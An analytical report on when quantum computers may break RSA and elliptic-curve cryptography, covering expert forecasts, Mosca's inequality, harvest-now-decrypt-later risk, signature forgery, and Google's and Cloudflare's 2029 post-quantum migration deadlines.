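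A company's roadmap sets out its targets, partly for customers and investors. DARPA, the US defence research agency, is independently testing such plans. In October it moved Atom Computing, IBM, IonQ and Diraq into the final stage of a programme to determine whether anyone can build a useful quantum computer by 2033, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer*. A machine could be useful in chemistry, for example, but still be too small to break a key. Atom Computing says the stage brings up to $300 million. Oratomic raised $475 million in the same month, according to Dotson (2026) in *Oratomic raises $475M for neutral-atom quantum computing, Universal Quantum nets $100M+*. This investment will speed up the work, but it is better evidence of what investors expect than of whether the machine can be built.

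### The case for about 2030

In April, Cloudflare (2026) gave the fullest public argument for an early date. Breaking cryptography requires progress in hardware, error correction and algorithms. Different people work on each, and an improvement in one multiplies the value of improvements in the others. Suppose error-corrected neutral-atom machines grow from 500 to 2,000 atoms, while better codes and better algorithms each cut the number of atoms required by 30%. The requirement falls from 9,739 to about 4,800, and the gap between atoms required and atoms available shrinks from 20-fold to less than 2.5-fold, without a dramatic advance in any of the three fields.

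Cloudflare also points out that several kinds of hardware are competing. None has yet been shown to scale, but anyone who dismisses the threat has to believe that they will all fail. This argument is sound, but its strength depends on whether the approaches would fail for separate reasons. If five approaches each had an independent 10% chance of producing a CRQC by 2030, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 41%. If they all depended on solving the same problem, it would stay close to 10%.

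Cloudflare also infers a date from Google's behaviour. Google had set a 2029 migration deadline and placed post-quantum authentication ahead of protection against harvesting. Since attackers can't forge anything until a CRQC exists, Cloudflare concludes that Google is worried about Q-Day as soon as 2030. Google knows its own hardware, so its choice deserves some weight. But replacing certificates and signatures takes years, and a company that put the chance of a CRQC by 2030 at only one in ten could sensibly make the same choice. Cloudflare also reports that the chief technology officer of IBM Quantum Safe, IBM's post-quantum business, can't rule out "moonshot attacks" on high-value targets as early as 2029, but this doesn't indicate how likely such attacks are.

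Scott Aaronson, a quantum-computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Semafor in March that migrating by 2029 "would be wise" (*Cryptography must prepare for quantum computing, Google warns*). A month later, he wrote in *Will you heed my warnings NOW?* that hardware and error-correction experts whose judgment he trusts more than his own had told him a machine able to break deployed cryptography ought to be possible by around 2029. He added that the experts might be overoptimistic and that he is "not a timing guy".

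Filippo Valsorda, who maintains cryptography software for the Go programming language, changed his mind within months. He had been drafting an article that advised taking time over signatures, but in *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines* (2026) he says he wants the migration finished by 2029. He says he doesn't understand the physics and relies on Aaronson and on Google's security engineers.

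These forecasts partly depend on one another. Cloudflare infers its date from Google, Valsorda defers to Google and Aaronson, and Aaronson relays the views of experts he doesn't name. Much of the case for 2029 or 2030 therefore comes from a small group of people close to the hardware. They know the most about it, but some of them also have companies to promote.

### The case for later

The main reason to expect a later date is that the separate results may be hard to combine in one machine, and their gains multiply only if one machine can use all of them at once. Each result comes from a machine built to show that result, and combining them can create problems that none of the experiments had. For example, a larger array needs more laser power, a longer run requires replacing more lost atoms without disturbing the rest, and faster cycles leave less time for every step.

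Forecasts in this field have also long been too optimistic. Valsorda recalls the joke that quantum computers have been ten years away for 30 years, though he thinks it no longer holds. The technical results of the past two years partly support him, since logical qubits that become more reliable as they get larger are a real change. But these results don't show how long the remaining engineering will take.

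Some experts expect a CRQC to take many years. Bill Coish, a physicist at McGill University, considers the obstacles facing each kind of hardware, from lost photons to the slow cycles of neutral atoms, to be mostly engineering problems. He expects someone to break RSA within 15 to 20 years. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a June paper on Bitcoin that takes Google's estimate into account, treats even 2035 as an optimistic date for a CRQC. a16z crypto's *Quantum computing and blockchains*, from an investor in cryptocurrency companies, calls timelines "frequently overstated" but still recommends post-quantum encryption immediately for data that must stay secret.

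A few prominent researchers doubt that practical quantum computers will ever exist. Aaronson reports that the computer scientist Leonid Levin still regards quantum computing as "100% a hoax and garbage", and that no experiment of the past quarter-century has changed his mind. A commenter on the same post names the mathematician Gil Kalai as another doubter. In some experiments, logical errors have fallen as the number of physical qubits grew, which is evidence against the view that error correction can't work, though the machines have so far been small.

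### Dates and probabilities

Mosca and Piani run the best-known survey for the Global Risk Institute. Since 2019, they have asked experts how likely it is that a machine will be able to break RSA-2048 in 24 hours. Experts choose from broad ranges of probability. The "optimistic" average uses the upper ends of those ranges and the "pessimistic" average uses the lower ends, so the two figures are not a margin of error. The table compares the two latest editions, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* and *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*.

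Some forecasts come from individuals. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein made his in 2023 and restated it in April 2026 (Bernstein, 2026). Marin Ivezic, a security consultant, based his forecast in *Predicting 2030* on results from 2025. Justin Drake, an Ethereum researcher, gave his odds after the March papers, according to Bankless' *Justin Drake puts quantum q-day odds at 50% by 2032*.

| Forecast | What the machine breaks | Estimate | Takes in the March papers? |
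|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, secret machine | RSA-2048 | 50% by 2029 | No |
| Bernstein, public machine | RSA-2048 | 50% by 2032 | No |
| Ivezic | RSA-2048 | 2030, give or take two years | No |
| Mosca and Piani, 2024 survey | RSA-2048 in 24 hours | 19–34% within 10 years | No |
| Mosca and Piani, 2025 survey | RSA-2048 in 24 hours | 28–49% within 10 years, 51–70% within 15 | No |
| Drake | Cryptography in use | 10% by 2030, 50% by 2032 | Yes |
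| Experts cited by Aaronson | Cryptography in use | Possible by around 2029 | Yes |

The average in the 2025 survey passes 50% between 10 and 15 years out, or roughly 2035 to 2040. In a review of the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Ivezic (2026) notes that six of the 26 experts put the ten-year chance above 70%, while seven put it at 5% or less. The number of respondents had fallen from 37 two years earlier, and none works in China. With so few people and such broad ranges, two or three changed answers could move the average noticeably, so the rise since 2024 may be partly noise.

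No forecaster in the table gave odds on the same question before and after the March papers, so the numbers don't directly show the papers' effect. Some people already expected a CRQC around 2030. Bernstein warned in 2023 that forecasters commonly ignore advances in algorithms, and someone who had allowed for such advances would have had less reason to change their estimate in March.

Most of the forecasts also concern RSA-2048. Shaw argues in *Q-Day accelerated timeline across wider attack surface* that this benchmark is now misleading because quantum computers will break elliptic curves much earlier. Oratomic's estimates support this, so dates from surveys about RSA are probably too late for elliptic curves.

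A planner who had expected quantum computers to break elliptic-curve cryptography in 2035 or later can reasonably move that date to the early 2030s because of these papers. IBM's roadmap and Drake's odds both point to about 2032. A CRQC by the end of 2029 is possible, but considerably less likely than not given the hardware shown so far.

### Progress that nobody publishes

The public evidence could be out of date. At the end of 2025, Aaronson warned that researchers would at some point stop publishing detailed estimates of what it takes to break deployed cryptography, and Cloudflare says that point has passed. Valsorda repeats Aaronson's comparison to nuclear fission research, which researchers stopped publishing between 1939 and 1940.

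Researchers have withheld results. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) says that a year earlier he had found a way to cut the resources needed for quantum attacks on elliptic curves by a factor of ten. He had published similar improvements before, but this time people questioned whether publishing was wise. So for months, defenders relied on resource estimates that at least one person at Google knew were far too high.

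A laboratory that publishes nothing may have a secret breakthrough or may be stuck, so its silence doesn't show progress. Silence would be stronger evidence if a field that had been publishing freely suddenly stopped, but that hasn't happened here. New resource estimates appeared throughout 2026, and companies were still announcing hardware results in December.

An algorithm is also easier to hide than a machine, because one researcher can keep an algorithm secret, while a machine with thousands of qubits needs staff, specialised suppliers and a great deal of money. A hidden CRQC would most likely be in a government laboratory, since companies that depend on investors have a strong reason to announce a success.

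Mosca and Piani asked their experts how far covert work could shift the timeline. Most of the 22 who answered said two years or more, and 27% said more than three. These are guesses, since few of the experts could have seen such work, but they give a reasonable size for the adjustment. Bernstein similarly forecasts a secret machine three years before a public one. Secrecy is a good reason to give early dates more weight, but it doesn't make any particular early date likely.

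### Choosing a deadline from the risk

An organisation can choose a deadline without knowing when Q-Day will come. Valsorda argues that the relevant question is "are you 100% sure a CRQC will NOT exist in 2030?" He doesn't see how a non-expert could hear what the experts are saying and put the chance of a CRQC in 2030 below 1%. He writes that even if a CRQC would most likely not be built in anyone's lifetime, users want much better than even odds of being secure.

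Let *F*(*t*) be the probability that a CRQC exists by date *t*. An organisation that finishes migrating at *t* has a probability *F*(*t*) of being late. If the highest probability it can accept is *p*, its deadline is the latest date at which *F*(*t*) is no greater than *p*. The median forecast, where *F*(*t*) reaches 50%, is the right deadline only for an organisation that would accept a 50% chance of being late.

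The following probabilities are invented to show how this works:

| By the end of | Chance that a CRQC exists |
|---|---|
| 2029 | 1% |
| 2032 | 5% |
| 2034 | 10% |
| 2040 | 50% |

Someone with this forecast is fairly sceptical and thinks 2040 is the most reasonable single date. But if they run a bank that can accept only a 1% chance of being late, they have to finish migrating by the end of 2029. A company that can accept a 10% chance has until the end of 2034, or 2030 with Drake's odds.

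New evidence can also change the deadline without changing the median. Suppose the sceptic reads the March papers and, because a smaller machine would now be enough, raises the chance for 2029 from 1% to 3% but keeps the median at 2040. The bank's deadline then moves to before the end of 2029.

How much risk to accept depends on costs, which Valsorda's 1% test leaves out. If finishing a year sooner costs an extra $2 million and would prevent a $100 million loss if Q-Day fell in that year, the earlier date is worth paying for when the chance of that happening is above 2%. A rushed migration can also introduce faults, which is part of a16z crypto's objection to moving everything at once. Organisations with the same forecast can therefore reasonably choose different deadlines, and one organisation can set different deadlines for different systems.

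Planners who apply Mosca's theorem should use the date when the risk of a CRQC first exceeds what they can accept. They tend to use their best guess for its arrival instead, which for the bank in the example is 11 years later.

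## Traffic recorded today and decrypted later

An adversary can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once a CRQC exists, so migrating late to post-quantum encryption does damage even before one is built. In a 2020 release from the US research institute RAND, *Future Quantum Computers May Pose Threat to Today's Most-Secure Communications*, the economist Evan Peet called this a "retroactive risk".

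### What an adversary has to record

*Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) divides harvest now, decrypt later (HNDL) attacks into harvesting, storage and decryption. Only decryption needs a quantum computer, so an attacker can record traffic without any ability to break its encryption.

The adversary needs both the opening messages, in which the two sides exchange public keys, and the encrypted data that follows. Without the opening messages, the adversary would have to break AES, which a CRQC can't do. Those messages total only about 2,000 bytes on a modern web connection, so storing them costs almost nothing. If the two sides used post-quantum encryption, as over two-thirds of browser traffic to Cloudflare did by June, the recording is useless unless someone breaks ML-KEM.

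Anyone on the route can record the traffic, including internet providers, the operators of cables and data centres, and any government that taps their equipment or orders them to cooperate. A tap only copies the traffic, so neither end notices it. *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza et al., 2026) treats a state as the typical adversary. A criminal group could record traffic too, but it has less reason to keep it for a decade. According to Goldberg and Voci, traffic on the public internet is the easiest to harvest, because an adversary has to break into a company's own network to record the traffic inside it.

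A later upgrade can't protect traffic that an adversary has already recorded, because re-encrypting or deleting the original doesn't change the adversary's copy. The owner can only make the contents useless, for example by changing a password or cancelling a payment card, which isn't possible for a medical diagnosis or the name of an informant.

Advance warning of Q-Day doesn't help with old recordings either, because it can protect only traffic that hasn't been sent yet. This is true even if Parker (2023), *When a Quantum Computer Is Able to Break Our Encryption*, is right that a CRQC won't be a secret and that defenders will probably see the threat coming in time.

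### Mosca's inequality with dates

Under Mosca's theorem, an organisation has a problem if the years its data must stay secret (*X*) and the years its migration takes (*Y*) add up to more than the years until Q-Day (*Z*):

*X* + *Y* > *Z*

The inequality follows from when each message is sent. A message sent at time *t* must stay secret until *t* + *X*. It is exposed if it is sent before the migration ends and Q-Day comes before *t* + *X*. The period in which sent messages are exposed therefore starts *X* years before Q-Day and lasts until the migration ends. Its length is *X* + *Y* − *Z* years, and if that is zero or less, no messages are exposed.

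Suppose an organisation must keep its records secret for ten years and will finish migrating in December 2030. Counting from December 2026, *X* is 10 and *Y* is 4. If Q-Day comes at the end of 2035, *Z* is 9 and five years of traffic are exposed, from 2026 to 2030. The organisation has already sent about one year of that traffic. If Q-Day comes at the end of 2030, *Z* is 4 and ten years of traffic are exposed, from 2021 to 2030. The organisation has already sent about six years of it.

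Moving Q-Day from 2035 to 2030 also exposes the traffic of 2021 to 2025, which has already been sent, so even an instant migration couldn't protect it. In both cases, the organisation can still protect only the traffic it will send from 2027 to 2030. Each year by which it shortens the migration protects one more year of records. Google Cloud aims to finish its protection against harvesting by the end of 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Cloud Targets 2027 for First Major Post-Quantum Security Milestone*. An organisation that met the same date would cut the exposed period from five years to two if Q-Day came in 2035, and from ten to seven if it came in 2030.

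The March papers increase the likely loss from ten-year secrets but hardly change what to do about it, because there was already a good case for encrypting them with post-quantum algorithms when planners expected Q-Day in 2035. The papers matter more for data that needs protection for less time. A message sent today that must stay secret for five years is safe if Q-Day comes in 2035, but not if it comes in 2030.

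| Data must stay secret for | Exposed traffic, Q-Day at end of 2035 | Exposed traffic, Q-Day at end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | None | 2026–2030, about 1 year already sent |
| 10 years | 2026–2030, about 1 year already sent | 2021–2030, about 6 years already sent |
| 25 years | 2011–2030, about 16 years already sent | 2006–2030, about 21 years already sent |

These figures all assume that the migration ends in December 2030. They are upper limits because they also assume that an adversary recorded everything and can decrypt it all on Q-Day.

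### Which data stay valuable

Estimates of *X*, the time data must stay confidential, differ greatly between sectors. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) estimates 25 to 75 years or more for national-security information, 25 to 50 years or more for health records, decades for legal advice, and five to ten years for payment data. The first range comes from US declassification rules, which have tiers of 25, 50 and 75 years. Health records need protection for the patient's lifetime, and a lawyer's duty of confidentiality continues after the client's death.

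The range for payment data has a weaker basis because it comes from rules on how long firms must keep records, rather than how long those records must stay secret. A stolen card number is of little use once the card has expired, but a list of what somebody bought and where could embarrass them for much longer.

The data that must stay secret longest also tend to sit in the systems that are slowest to migrate. The same study puts migration time at five to ten years or more for national-security systems, many of which have cryptography built into equipment, and at a few months to two years for cloud payment systems. That makes *X* + *Y* at least 30 years for state secrets and at most about 12 for payments. State secrets therefore fail Mosca's test on any plausible date for Q-Day, while the result for payments depends on the date.

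How long identity data stay sensitive depends on the type. A passport number changes with the passport, but a person can't replace a fingerprint or a genome, and a genome also reveals something about relatives who aren't born yet. Trade secrets vary even more. A manufacturing process may be worth stealing for decades, while a confidential bid loses most of its value once the customer picks a supplier.

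Much internet traffic is worthless within days or months, including one-time login codes, unpublished company results and the location of a delivery van. Most login tokens and credentials will have expired long before a CRQC can recover them, but passwords and access keys that nobody changes will still work. Blanco-Romero and colleagues count tokens and credentials among the most valuable things an adversary could collect, which is true for a thief who can use them today.

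### How much a first machine could open

A modern connection uses a fresh key pair each time, so a CRQC has to break a new key for every recorded session. The number of keys it can break in a year therefore limits how much of an archive its owner can read. These limits follow from the running times that Cain and colleagues, Londe and Babbush and colleagues estimate, if each machine runs all year without a failure:

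| Machine | Key | Time per key | Keys per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral atoms, about 10,000 qubits | 256-bit curve | Just under 3 years | About one every 3 years |
| Neutral atoms, about 102,000 qubits | RSA-2048 | 97 days | 3 or 4 |
| Neutral atoms, about 26,000 qubits | 256-bit curve | 10 days | 36 |
| Cat qubits, about 23,000 | RSA-2048 | 3.14 days | 116 |
| Cat qubits, at most 30,000 | 256-bit curve | 1 hour | About 8,800 |
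| Superconducting, under 500,000 qubits | 256-bit curve | 18 or 23 minutes | 23,000 to 29,000 |
| The same, with half the work done in advance | 256-bit curve | 9 minutes | About 58,000 |

The figure of 58,000 is too high for a single machine working through an archive, because the machine would have to repeat the advance work for each key. It could approach 58,000 only by sharing that work between keys. Babbush and colleagues mention that earlier work by Litinski does something similar for nine keys at a time.

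Even the highest figure is tiny compared with the traffic. Blanco-Romero and colleagues estimate that the world's internet carries roughly ten trillion sessions a day. Suppose an adversary recorded 1% of them for a year. In its first year, a machine that breaks 58,000 keys a year could open about one in 600 million of the recorded sessions, and a machine that breaks 36 could open about one in a trillion.

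Some keys can decrypt more than one session, though. In an older way of setting up web connections, dropped from the current version of the protocol, the browser encrypts a secret with the server's long-term RSA key. Whoever recovers that key can read every recorded session that relied on it. Oratomic estimates that an RSA key takes ten to a hundred times as long to break as an elliptic-curve key, but the RSA key could be the better target if it decrypts years of a ministry's traffic. Encrypted e-mail has a similar weakness, because people often keep one key pair for years. Browsers can also resume an earlier session without a new key agreement, in which case breaking the first session exposes the later ones.

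Defenders can also make recorded traffic slower to decrypt by changing keys more often. SSH, the protocol that administrators use to control remote machines, can agree on a fresh key in the middle of a session. In tests by Blanco-Romero and colleagues, the setting that changed keys most often split a 5-megabyte transfer across 37 keys and added only about 2% to the data. A machine that takes ten days to break each key would need about a year to read the whole transfer. They recommend this as an extra layer of protection, since only post-quantum cryptography removes the problem. Changing keys also does little to protect a short secret sent at the start of a session, because breaking the first key exposes it.

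A slow machine would also have other uses, such as forging signatures, which would leave fewer of the 36 keys it could break each year for decrypting the archive. Its operators might decrypt diplomatic cables or weapon designs, but they would almost certainly never get to an ordinary person's browsing from 2026.

An adversary could still decrypt archived traffic after the first year. If it could break 36 keys in the first year and doubled its capacity each year, it could break about 37,000 a year a decade later. For data of middling value, the *Z* in Mosca's inequality should therefore run to the date when an adversary has enough capacity to decrypt that data, which may be years after Q-Day. This gives many businesses more time than the standard calculation does, but relying on it is risky. A business doesn't know how an adversary ranks its data, and a fast-clock machine could shorten the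 extra time to almost nothing.

### The cost of storage and the problem of selection

One objection to the HNDL threat is that nobody could afford to store so much traffic. Blanco-Romero and colleagues tested this using a commercial cloud price of $12.16 per terabyte per year:

| Share of world internet traffic | Volume per year | Cost of storing one year's traffic for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88 million terabytes | $1.1 billion |
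| 10% | 880 million terabytes | $11 billion |
| 100% | 8.8 billion terabytes | $107 billion |

Their conclusion that storage is no real obstacle for a powerful state goes too far for 100% capture, which would cost more each year than most countries spend on their armed forces. The annual cost would grow as each year's traffic was added to the archive, much of which would be streamed video. Storing even 1% would cost somewhere between $10 billion and $100 billion over ten years. These totals leave out the cost of intercepting the traffic, which may be large and which nobody outside the agencies can estimate well.

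The objection does not apply to a narrower harvest, because almost any intelligence agency could afford to keep everything that one embassy or defence contractor sends. A line that carries one gigabit per second continuously for a year produces about 3,900 terabytes. Storing that would cost about $48,000 a year at the cloud price. Magnetic tape costs about $5.25 per terabyte, so the tapes would cost around $21,000 once, and they can last more than 50 years.

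An adversary can often tell which encrypted traffic is worth keeping, although sceptics doubt this too. Encryption hides the contents of a connection but usually not the server's address, and often not the website's name, so a recorder can keep the traffic of a hospital or a ministry and discard the rest. Encrypted Client Hello, a newer web feature, hides the website's name. It helps most when many sites share the same addresses, as they do behind a large hosting provider, because the recorder must then guess from the size and timing of the traffic or keep everything. A ministry that runs its own servers at its own address gains much less.

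The cost of decryption used to be a better reason than the cost of storage to doubt that adversaries would record traffic and decrypt it later. Blanco-Romero and colleagues, who published four weeks before Google, assumed that breaking each 256-bit key would take about 100 billion Toffoli gates. Google's designs need less than a thousandth of that. A quantum computer able to run them would still be very expensive, but the March papers considerably weakened the argument that an adversary couldn't afford to use one on old traffic.

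### The evidence that anyone is harvesting

Official warnings have become firmer. In August 2023 the NSA, the US codebreaking agency, and two other agencies warned that attackers "could target" sensitive information now and decrypt it later with quantum computers. On 2 December 2026 the NSA (2026) wrote that "adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities become available", but it did not name an adversary or describe a case.

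The NSA should be well placed to know, since it intercepts foreign communications itself. But it was also trying to persuade the operators of secret government systems to migrate faster, and a statement without details is hard to weigh. The word "capabilities" covers more than quantum computers. The NSA was responding partly to weaknesses that AI companies had found in cryptography now in use, and recorded traffic becomes readable however its encryption is broken. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes a joint statement by the NSA and two other US government bodies that those advances pose no "immediate and widespread threat".

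The evidence for bulk interception itself is much better. Blanco-Romero and colleagues cite well-documented state programmes that copy encrypted traffic from the main fibre-optic cables, and Russian laws that make internet providers pay for collection. These programmes show that states can access and store the traffic, but not that anyone keeps it to decrypt with a quantum computer.

Suspicious diversions of traffic are weaker evidence of harvesting. In a 2023 feature, Tech Monitor recounts that traffic from Canada to South Korea repeatedly passed through China in 2016, and traffic from more than 200 networks passed through Russia in 2020. Some diversions are accidents. Yuval Shavitt of Tel Aviv University, who studies such diversions, said their purpose was "beyond our ability to investigate".

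Few of the experts in that feature would say that harvesting was definitely happening. Andersen Cheng, whose company sells post-quantum encryption, said it was, but conceded that he couldn't identify a single incident. Robert Hannigan, a former head of the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, called it only "a sensible working assumption". He pointed out that a data theft doesn't show what the thief means to do with the data.

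Ross Anderson, a Cambridge professor of security engineering, was more sceptical. He thought Western, Russian and Chinese agencies were much more interested in exploiting current flaws in telephone networks than in storing large amounts of traffic to decrypt later. That is a fair point about priorities, since current flaws give an agency secrets immediately. But an agency can do both, because keeping a small archive of carefully chosen traffic takes few resources from its other work.

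Anderson also cited the best historical precedent, the Venona project, in which American codebreakers spent decades decrypting thousands of Soviet messages from the Second World War. Soviet mistakes in preparing the keys made this possible without a new kind of computer, but the codebreakers could exploit those mistakes only because somebody had kept the messages. Venona gives intelligence agencies a reason to store important traffic even if they doubt that a CRQC will come soon.

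Some states are therefore probably storing encrypted traffic from high-value targets, but it is much less likely that anyone is storing most of the internet's traffic. The lack of public proof is little evidence either way, because a passive tap leaves no trace for the victim to find and, as Cheng noted, an agency that caught a rival harvesting traffic wouldn't want to reveal how it knew.

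## Forged signatures and the move of deadlines to 2029

The owner of a CRQC could also forge signatures, because a signature made with a recovered private key would pass the same checks as a genuine one. The attacker wouldn't have to break into the key holder's systems, and the key holder would still have the key, so there would be no sign of a theft.

### What a forger could do

On the web, the most useful keys for an attacker to break belong to certificate authorities. Bas Westerbaan, who leads Cloudflare's post-quantum migration, told Software Engineering Daily (2026) that browsers trust hundreds of authorities and that an attacker needs to break the key of only one. The attacker could choose the easiest key to break, which on a neutral-atom machine would be an elliptic-curve key rather than an RSA key. With a forged certificate, an attacker on the same network as a bank's customer could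 impersonate the bank. Upgrading the bank's server doesn't prevent this. Educated Guesswork's *How to manage a quantum computing emergency* points out that the attacker can forge the whole chain of certificates and that the real server need not be part of the connection.

Forged signatures would also let intruders into private systems, where they would be hard to tell from authorised users. Administrators use key pairs to log in to remote machines, and many companies run their own certificate authorities to identify their servers and programs. In March 2026 Amazon's cloud business added ML-DSA to a service that accepts certificates from these authorities. AWS's *IAM Roles Anywhere now supports post-quantum digital certificates* (2026) attributes the change to the risk that a weakened signature algorithm could let an intruder issue certificates and gain access.

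Phones, computers and newer cars install an update if its signature matches the manufacturer's key, often automatically so that manufacturers can fix flaws quickly. An attacker who forged a signature could use the same mechanism to install their own program without the user clicking on anything. Westerbaan owns a second-hand car that is new enough to unlock remotely but probably too old to get post-quantum updates. He hopes the manufacturer will send such cars one last update that turns off remote updates.

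Some systems may not migrate in time. Certain processors use built-in keys to prove to a remote computer what software they are running. Valsorda has heard of no progress on post-quantum versions of this feature, and he now plans to treat it as barely more than an extra layer of protection. He also warns that cryptocurrencies and other systems in which a key is the user's identity will have to either leave users exposed or lock them out if a CRQC arrives before these systems migrate.

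### Why the date of Q-Day changes the order

Forgery differs from the decryption of recorded traffic in ways that affect when an organisation has to act:

| | Recorded traffic | Forged signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Data or systems at risk | Anything sent before the migration | Whatever still trusts the old keys on Q-Day |
| What one broken key opens | Usually one session | Everything that trusts the key |
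| Effect of migrating just before Q-Day | Earlier recordings stay exposed | Protection, if the old keys no longer work |
| Chance that the victim notices | Almost none | Depends on the target |
| Repair afterwards | None for the leaked data | Replace the key and undo the damage |

In Mosca's inequality, *X*, the time the protection must last, is zero for most signatures, because a forgery can't alter a login that is already over. An organisation is therefore late only if *Y*, the time its migration takes, is longer than *Z*, the time until Q-Day. An organisation that needs five years to replace its signing keys and certificates can start as late as the end of 2030 if Q-Day comes at the end of 2035, but should have started by the end of 2025 if Q-Day comes at the end of 2030.

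If Q-Day comes five years earlier, a signature migration that could have started four years from now should have started a year ago. The earlier date hardly changes the plan for protecting ten-year secrets, so the March papers gave planners more reason to revise their plans for signatures than for encryption.

Devices with a permanent key are an exception, because for them *X* is the service life. Schmieg, Kölbl and Endignoux (2024), in *Google's Threat model for Post-Quantum Cryptography*, explain that manufacturers usually fix the key for checking firmware (the low-level software that starts a device) in the chip. If a car built at the end of 2026 had such a key and was driven for 15 years, attackers could forge its firmware for the last six years with Q-Day at the end of 2035, or for the last 11 with Q-Day at the end of 2030. AWS's *Migrating to quantum-resistant cryptography* calls it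 urgent to build post-quantum keys into industrial controllers, vehicles and satellites.

For other signatures, there is a reasonable case for waiting. a16z crypto argues that signatures "face a different calculus" from encryption, since nobody can forge them before a capable quantum computer exists and the new ones are larger and slower. Valsorda abandoned an article this spring that would have recommended using the remaining years to adapt protocols designed on the assumption that signatures would always be small. He thinks a 2029 deadline leaves no time for that, so most systems will have to fit large ML-DSA signatures into formats designed for small ones. If Q-Day comes in 2040, the industry will have accepted clumsier protocols for little benefit.

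### Cloudflare's argument for starting now

On 7 April 2026 Cloudflare published a detailed case for making authentication the top priority. It starts from the possibility that Q-Day is only a few years away and runs as follows:

1. The first CRQCs will be scarce and expensive.
2. Attackers will therefore use them on keys that unlock large assets or give lasting access.
3. Those keys sit in long chains of dependencies, so replacing them takes years.
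4. Organisations therefore have to start now, with their long-lived keys first.

The running times in Oratomic's paper support the first premise for slow-clock machines, because a machine that breaks 36 keys a year can't attack everyone. In Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline*, Sharon Goldberg of Cloudflare argues that attackers look for the easiest way in, so they have little reason to use a quantum computer on a company with unpatched software or staff who click on malicious links. The most likely early victims are therefore organisations that are valuable and otherwise well defended.

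The second premise rests on how much a single signing key can open, and for how long:

| Key | What a forger could do | What ends the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Root certificate of a certificate authority | Impersonate any website | Browsers and operating systems stop trusting the authority |
| Code-signing key | Pass off malicious software as genuine | Devices stop accepting the key, which some can't do |
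| API key, which identifies one program to another | Read or change data as that program | The service stops accepting the key |
| Remote-login key | Control a server as its administrator | The server stops accepting the key |

In every case, someone must first discover the attack. Valsorda thinks breaking even one key a month could be catastrophic. The danger to API keys is narrower than it appears in the table, because it applies directly only to those that use public-key signatures. Schmieg and colleagues note that access tokens based on symmetric cryptography are not affected.

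In 2024, Schmieg and colleagues predicted that the first targets would be long-lived keys, such as those behind certificates, and stored communications of high interest. If quantum computers are scarce, attackers will probably choose their targets carefully, and some could be old diplomatic cables instead of signing keys.

The third premise is the strongest. Cloudflare describes the move to post-quantum encryption as "one big push", but Westerbaan expects authentication to take three or four pushes, spread over years. Certificate authorities have to be ready first. Browsers and other clients then need the new root certificates, and both clients and servers need software that supports them. Operators install new certificates beside the old ones and later turn off the old cryptography, since an attacker could otherwise force a connection back to it. Finally, they replace the passwords and access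 tokens that the old system had protected.

An attacker needs only one overlooked key, and it may belong to a supplier. Cloudflare advises companies to consider their banks and utilities as well as the firms whose software they run. The move from SHA-1, an old hash function, to its successor suggests that this migration will also be slow. Valsorda recalls that the earlier one "took forever", although it affected far fewer systems and the new function was a better plug-in replacement.

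The conclusion depends on how likely an early Q-Day is. Westerbaan put the chance of a CRQC in 2029 at "maybe 1%" and said only that nobody can exclude one by 2030. At those odds, Cloudflare's 2029 target is insurance, which makes sense for a company that carries traffic for much of the web because one forged key could harm a very large number of people. The same deadline makes less sense as a rule for every device that holds a cryptographic key. Westerbaan gives the example of an office car park, where replacing the whole entry system may not be worthwhile just to stop somebody with a quantum computer from parking for free.

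### The case for quiet decryption

Cloudflare also describes a situation in which attackers might not forge signatures. The owner of a fast-clock machine could break many keys a day, so it wouldn't have to reserve the machine for the most valuable ones. It might still use the machine only to decrypt recorded traffic, because the victims would never find out. Sophie Schmieg, a cryptographer at Google, compares this to Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. The Allies read Enigma messages for years and kept this secret so that Germany wouldn't change its ciphers. A forged certificate could reveal that a CRQC exists and push everyone else to finish migrating.

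In 2024, Schmieg and colleagues expected that a state would probably build the first CRQC and try to use it in ways it could deny. Aumasson (2026) argued in a talk at the Black Hat Asia security conference that a secret quantum computer has much more valuable uses than stealing cryptocurrency.

This accurately describes what an intelligence agency would want, but it doesn't make signatures safe. Some forgeries are hard to detect: if an intruder logs in with a forged signature, investigators will probably suspect a stolen key, since key theft is fairly common. A state at war might also decide that shutting down an enemy's power grid was worth revealing the machine. A criminal group that got access to one would have less reason to keep it secret.

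Decryption can also let an attacker break in without forging a signature. Educated Guesswork notes that a decrypted connection can expose a password or a cookie, the small file that keeps a user logged in, which the attacker can then use to impersonate the user. A quantum computer that takes 18 minutes to break each key could often do this before the cookie expired. Post-quantum encryption would prevent this attack.

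For that reason, an organisation that still lacks post-quantum encryption should usually deploy it before replacing its certificates. Encryption is also quicker to deploy, and delay adds to the recorded traffic that a quantum computer could later decrypt. Google and Cloudflare had already deployed much of their post-quantum encryption when they put authentication first. Cloudflare had turned it on for all the websites it serves in 2022, and by April 2026 over 65% of human traffic to its network was protected this way.

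### Google's and Cloudflare's decisions

Google had different priorities in 2024. In their threat model that year, Schmieg and colleagues placed the main risk of a CRQC between 2034 and 2039. They called the recording of traffic the main reason for adopting post-quantum cryptography and saw a "relatively relaxed timeline" for software signatures. But they already thought that attacks on authenticity would often do far more widespread damage than attacks on secrecy.

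On 25 March 2026 Google set 2029 as the date for its migration. Schmieg and Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, announced the date in *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear*. They cite progress in quantum hardware and error correction, and new estimates of the resources needed for factoring. They also write that Google has changed its threat model to prioritise authentication, and recommend that other engineering teams do the same.

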